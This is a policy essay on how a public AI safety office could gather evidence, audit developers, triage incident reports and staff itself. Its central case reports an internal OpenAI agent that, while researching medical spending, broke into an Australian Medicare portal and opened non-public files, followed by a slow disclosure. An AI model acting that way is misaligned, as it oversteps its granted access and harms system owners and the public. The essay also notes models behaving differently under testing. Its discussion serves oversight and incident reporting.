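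How the office publishes the score affects which records companies show it. If it published only the midpoint of the first range, 65 per cent, a company that had kept none or one of its hidden duties would score higher by hiding its records, since its true score would be 50 or 60. A company that had kept two or three would score higher by opening them. Readers who understood this would assume that a closed company's true score was about 55, and the company with 60 would then want to open its records too. Economists call this unraveling, and in theory only the worst company stays closed. In practice, companies also have genuine secrets, and few readers reason this way. The office should still publish the whole range and name the duties it could not check.

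### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | What the company knows about its training, tests and safeguards | The company chooses what to include and cannot report what it has missed |
| Outside audits | Whether controls match the company's claims | The company often chooses the auditor, pays it and limits the scope |
| Direct model testing | What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Testers may miss an ability, or the model may behave differently in a test |
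| Staff inside the company | Logs, drafts and internal disagreements | They may see only approved areas or grow too close to their hosts |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Few people take the risk, and each may know only part of the story |
| Incident reports | Failures that no test predicted | The company has to notice the incident, consider it reportable and be honest |

A second source adds much only if its errors are independent of the first's. An audit based on the developer's own documents will probably repeat any mistakes in them. A model test and a set of server logs make a better pair, because a developer that has misunderstood its model may still have accurate logs.

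Auditors have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, raised this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Her law bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or taking on an audit when a financial or other interest could impair their objectivity. They also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited, and they must keep their records for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, only registered auditors may do this work, though the governor has brought some deadlines forward.

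These rules cover an auditor's past but not its incentive to please a developer that might hire it again. The office could remove most of that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a levy on developers.

### Hungary's plan for teams inside laboratories

Hungary wants public officials to do some of the work that METR and others now do inside companies by invitation. In October 2026, it published an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that these experts would take part while a company develops and tests a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the work if they judged it too dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, says voluntary promises are not enough. The evaluators' presence would be mandatory, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, and they would need security clearance.

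Under such a plan, a developer could not choose its evaluators or send them away, which would fix the main weakness of the current arrangements. But most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, where the EU cannot simply send inspectors into a private building. It could require developers to admit inspectors as a condition of selling in Europe, although the AI Act's exemption for research would probably have to change first.

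Because the team could also stop a project, engineers might tell it less than they would tell METR. The EU could let the team report what it finds and have someone else in the Commission decide whether to stop a model. That might take longer, so the team would need a way to request a short emergency pause.

Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that California is considering a similar requirement, but with state-approved private verification organizations instead of officials.

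### Answering, publishing and escalating

Before publishing a finding, the office should send the developer a draft with a short deadline to reply, perhaps two weeks. The developer may show that the office misread a log. An office that can only persuade cannot insist on an answer unless a law requires the developer to respond, but it can publish the finding with a note that the developer did not reply.

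The finding should state whether the developer met the duty, broke it, or left the office unable to tell. It should also include the developer's reply and the date of the next check. If the evidence would help attackers, the office can publish only the conclusion and give the details to another public body with clearance, so at least someone outside the office can check its work.

An office without enforcement powers should agree in advance with a prosecutor on what a referral must contain and how soon the prosecutor will answer. Otherwise the prosecutor may not respond, even to a carefully documented breach. An office with enforcement powers needs to be able to compel compliance with its orders without a new lawsuit each time, which Canada's Information Commissioner still cannot do.

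California may soon get stronger powers for this last step. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set minimum standards itself, require independent verification during training, development and deployment, and have authority to order a shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations were not yet law when the podcaster Rob Wiblin urged listeners to support them in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

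### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and opened non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

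Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time; it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
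| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public. The email sat there for almost 36 hours, and then a weekend slowed the agency's checks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

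Offices with different powers would have learned of the breach at different times.

| Kind of office | When it could have known | What that depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-only, using public sources | 24 September | The government's announcement |
| Persuasion-only, with a voluntary agreement | From about 12 August | OpenAI choosing to mention it |
| With investigative powers | From about 12 August | Asking for the incident log at the right time |
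| With enforcement powers and a 72-hour reporting rule | About 15 August | A rule that covered the incident, and OpenAI obeying it |
| With enforcement powers and a 15-day reporting rule | About 27 August | The same |
| With its own staff inside OpenAI | From August, possibly earlier | Access to the agents' logs and time to search them |

Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach from other officials. A minister's adviser had suggested telling it soon because "we will get asked when they were advised". Even an office with investigative powers might have missed the breach for months if it asked for incident logs only once a year. A standing demand for a new log every two weeks would work better.

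OpenAI says it did not know about the breach until August, so a reporting deadline could not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest delay in the case. It found the breach by searching back through what it described as billions of agent runs. Inspectors reading a random sample would probably have missed it. If one run in a million contained a break-in, a sample of 100,000 runs would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

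Testing the developer's monitoring would be more practical. The office could plant harmless incidents, for example by having an agent make a forbidden connection to a server the office controls. If the developer caught 14 out of 20, it would be missing about three in ten real incidents, assuming those are as easy to notice as planted ones. The office would need investigative powers or the developer's consent to run such a test, and enforcement powers to make the developer fix poor monitoring.

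### Did any law require a report?

SB 53 was already in force, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that a loss of control is reportable only if it injures or kills someone. The breach is not known to have hurt anyone or come close to a catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

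The EU's duty to report serious incidents was in force too, but it mainly covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A security breach on a server in Australia, with no known access to personal data, would be hard to fit into that definition.

Even a report to California or Brussels might not have reached Australia. California's emergency office has no duty to warn a foreign government. A reporting law should also require the developer to tell the owner of the system its model entered, since the owner can fix the vulnerability.

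OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government had known about the breach for weeks, and a single referral might have been enough to prompt a police investigation.

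Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 also does not define "discover", even though companies have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Suppose an automatic monitor had flagged the Medicare breach on 1 August, an analyst had read the alert on 12 August, and a lawyer had confirmed the breach on 25 August. The deadline could then have been 16 August, 27 August or 9 September. OpenAI sent its email on 9 September, California time. A better rule would start the 15 days when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, and let the company correct its first report later.

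Australia plans to close the gap with a law in 2027 and a new regulator that can impose large penalties and evaluate models itself. Albanese said the recommendations he had accepted included mandatory reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a weaker recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because a company that has just discovered an embarrassing incident would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet. The protection should cover companies that discover an incident late, but not those that choose to conceal one.

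### Sorting the reports

A broader definition would bring in many more reports, and someone would have to decide which to read first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, along with which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Their advice on triage matters most for an office like California's, which cannot demand information that a report leaves out. They also want better testing, fuller incident reports, and state preparation for AI that automates AI research.

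Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low impact". That was probably right for a data breach, but the incident was much more serious as evidence about AI, because an agent with a harmless task had broken into a government server on its own initiative. An office should therefore triage each incident using two ratings, one for the harm done and one for what it reveals about the developer's control of its models. If either rating is high, the office should bring in a specialist the same day.

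The office also needs a contact point that someone monitors at night and on weekends. Hungary's paper proposes a network of national contact points for when a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. OpenAI would have known whom to call in Australia if the country had belonged to such a network.

Whoever runs the hacked system should not control what is published about the hack. While Services Australia was still investigating, its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would go public without the other. There are good reasons to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, but an agency may want to keep its own security failure secret for longer.

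### How many people, and how much to pay them

Suppose the office tracks ten developers with 40 duties each. If it checks each duty twice a year and each check takes three days, that is 2,400 days of work, or 12 people working 200 days a year. Putting a six-person team inside each of the five largest developers would add 30 people, and a desk staffed around the clock would add about five. That makes about 47 people, not counting lawyers and managers, which is more than the EU's safety unit has.

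At $250,000 a person, including overheads, the 47 people would cost just under $12 million a year, a little more than CAISI's budget for 2026.

Hiring specialists would be harder than paying for them. The EU AI Office has advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). The EU's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). Even so, most of its staff have technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

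AISI pays its technical experts about twice the normal civil service rate. Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that it can do this because the government counts their salaries as research spending. AISI also has a faster procedure for approving new staff. By contrast, the EU office hires its technology specialists on contracts that it renews each year for at most six years.

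Short contracts weaken independence as well as recruitment, because a specialist who has to leave within six years may well look for a job at one of the supervised companies, and will know this while writing about them. Farrell recommends moving toward permanent posts.

### Conflicts, secrets and political pressure

Many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that make them, so a ban on hiring former employees would deprive the office of much of its expertise. The office could instead keep them off their old employer's cases for a year or more, as California does with auditors, and require them to sell their shares. A waiting period before they can join a company they supervised would also help, although it would lead some applicants to decline the job.

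The office would hold details of unpatched security flaws and methods for defeating safeguards, which would make it a target for spies and criminals. It should therefore copy as little as possible and read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises. To let the office check whether a log had been altered after the inspectors left, the developer could give it a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone edited the file, its fingerprint would no longer match the one the office held, so the office could detect the change without keeping a copy.

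Legal protection from dismissal is useful but limited. By law, the president may remove an NTSB member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet two members lost their jobs within a year. An AI safety office could reduce the damage from dismissals by letting career staff publish findings when the top posts are empty. It could also publish on fixed dates, so that outsiders would notice if someone held a finding back. Requiring a quorum for findings would make the damage worse, because vacancies could then stop the office from issuing them, as they stopped the nuclear weapons safety board from issuing formal recommendations.

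A compulsory levy on developers, like New York's, protects the office's budget better than a yearly vote does. The legislature should set the formula in law so that neither ministers nor companies can cut the office's income after an unwelcome finding. The legislature could still repeal the levy, but it would have to do so in public.

### Who speaks for the people affected

The people with the most at stake in the Medicare case were Australians who had never asked OpenAI to do anything. They could not complain before 24 September because nobody had told them about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended voluntary reporting by users alongside mandatory reporting by developers, according to Mondaq. That would help a customer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice, but an office should take reports from anyone, including people who have never used the product.

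People still cannot complain about harm they do not see. The office could appoint an advocate for affected people, with a small staff and the right to propose new register entries, request an investigation and publish a dissent. The advocate should see draft findings at the same time as the developer. Otherwise the office will hear the developer's detailed objections before anyone has argued the other side, as happens when OBSI negotiates with a firm over a proposal that the customer has not seen.

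The advocate should not decide whether a developer broke a rule, because people would distrust a finding from someone whose job is to argue for one side. Like the Office of Advocacy, the advocate could also end up speaking mainly for organized groups. A yearly list of the cases the advocate raised and who first brought each one would show whether this was happening.
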